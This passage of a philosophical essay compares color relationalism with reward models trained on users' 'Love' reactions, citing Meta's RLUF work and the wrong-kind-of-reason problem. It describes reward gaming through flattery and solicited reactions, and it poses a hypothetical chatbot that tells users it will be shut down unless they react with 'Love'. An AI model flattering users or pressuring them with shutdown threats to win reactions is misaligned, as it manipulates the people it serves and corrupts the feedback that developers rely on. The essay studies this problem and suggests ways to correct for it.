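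*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained models using three reward models: one for users' reactions, one for helpfulness as judged by experts, and one for detecting harmful answers. A separate safety model is a sensible way to protect people who are affected by an answer but don't rate it, provided that it detects the harm. It may miss the harm in one-sided advice about a quarrel.

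### What a recorded choice stands for

Byrne and Hilbert objected that Cohen explains being red in terms of looking red, which uses the word he is trying to explain. Reward models seem to avoid this circularity. Meta, for example, trained one on whether users of its chatbot gave an answer a "Love" reaction. Anybody can tell whether a user selected "Love" without knowing what makes an answer good.

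The reaction counts no matter what caused it. A user might react to a compliment or a joke, or because the answer asked for a reaction. Theories that define good things as those it is fitting to desire have a similar problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* calls the wrong kind of reason problem. If someone offers you money to desire a thing, you have a reason to desire it, but the offer doesn't make the thing desirable. *Reasons or fittingness first* (Cosker Rowland, 2017) gives the example of an evil demon who will punish us unless we admire it. The threat gives us an excellent reason to admire the demon but doesn't make it admirable. A chatbot that told users it would be shut down unless they selected "Love" would give them the same kind of reason to select it.

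A developer might try to count only reactions produced in the right way. Cohen adds a similar condition for color, which rules out the telekinetic tomato. For color, the right way is a physical process that starts with light entering the eye, and a scientist could describe it without using color words. For answers, it isn't enough that the user read the answer and reacted, because people also read and react to flattery. It seems the user must react because of something good about the answer, but then the explanation of "good" itself uses the word "good".

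Another question is what "good for Ruth" and "good for Omar" have in common. Hardin raised the same problem for color relationalism, recalling that Socrates, given a list of virtues, asked what made them all virtues. Cohen admits that relationalism alone can't answer this, but says a theory of color experience could. For AI answers, the shared feature can't just be the "Love" reaction, since the chatbot that warns it will be shut down could get that from everyone. A better candidate is that each answer serves its user's purposes, but a record of reactions doesn't directly show whether it does.

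Developers can still make progress without a complete definition. They could show some users an answer with a compliment and others the same answer without it, then subtract the compliment's effect from the score. They could also discard reactions when the answer included a request for them. Meta did little filtering of this reward model's data, partly to avoid introducing biases. That concern is understandable because each correction depends on someone's judgment about what belongs in a good answer. For example, Ruth may see a kind word before the legal advice as padding, while a lonely user may have come for it.
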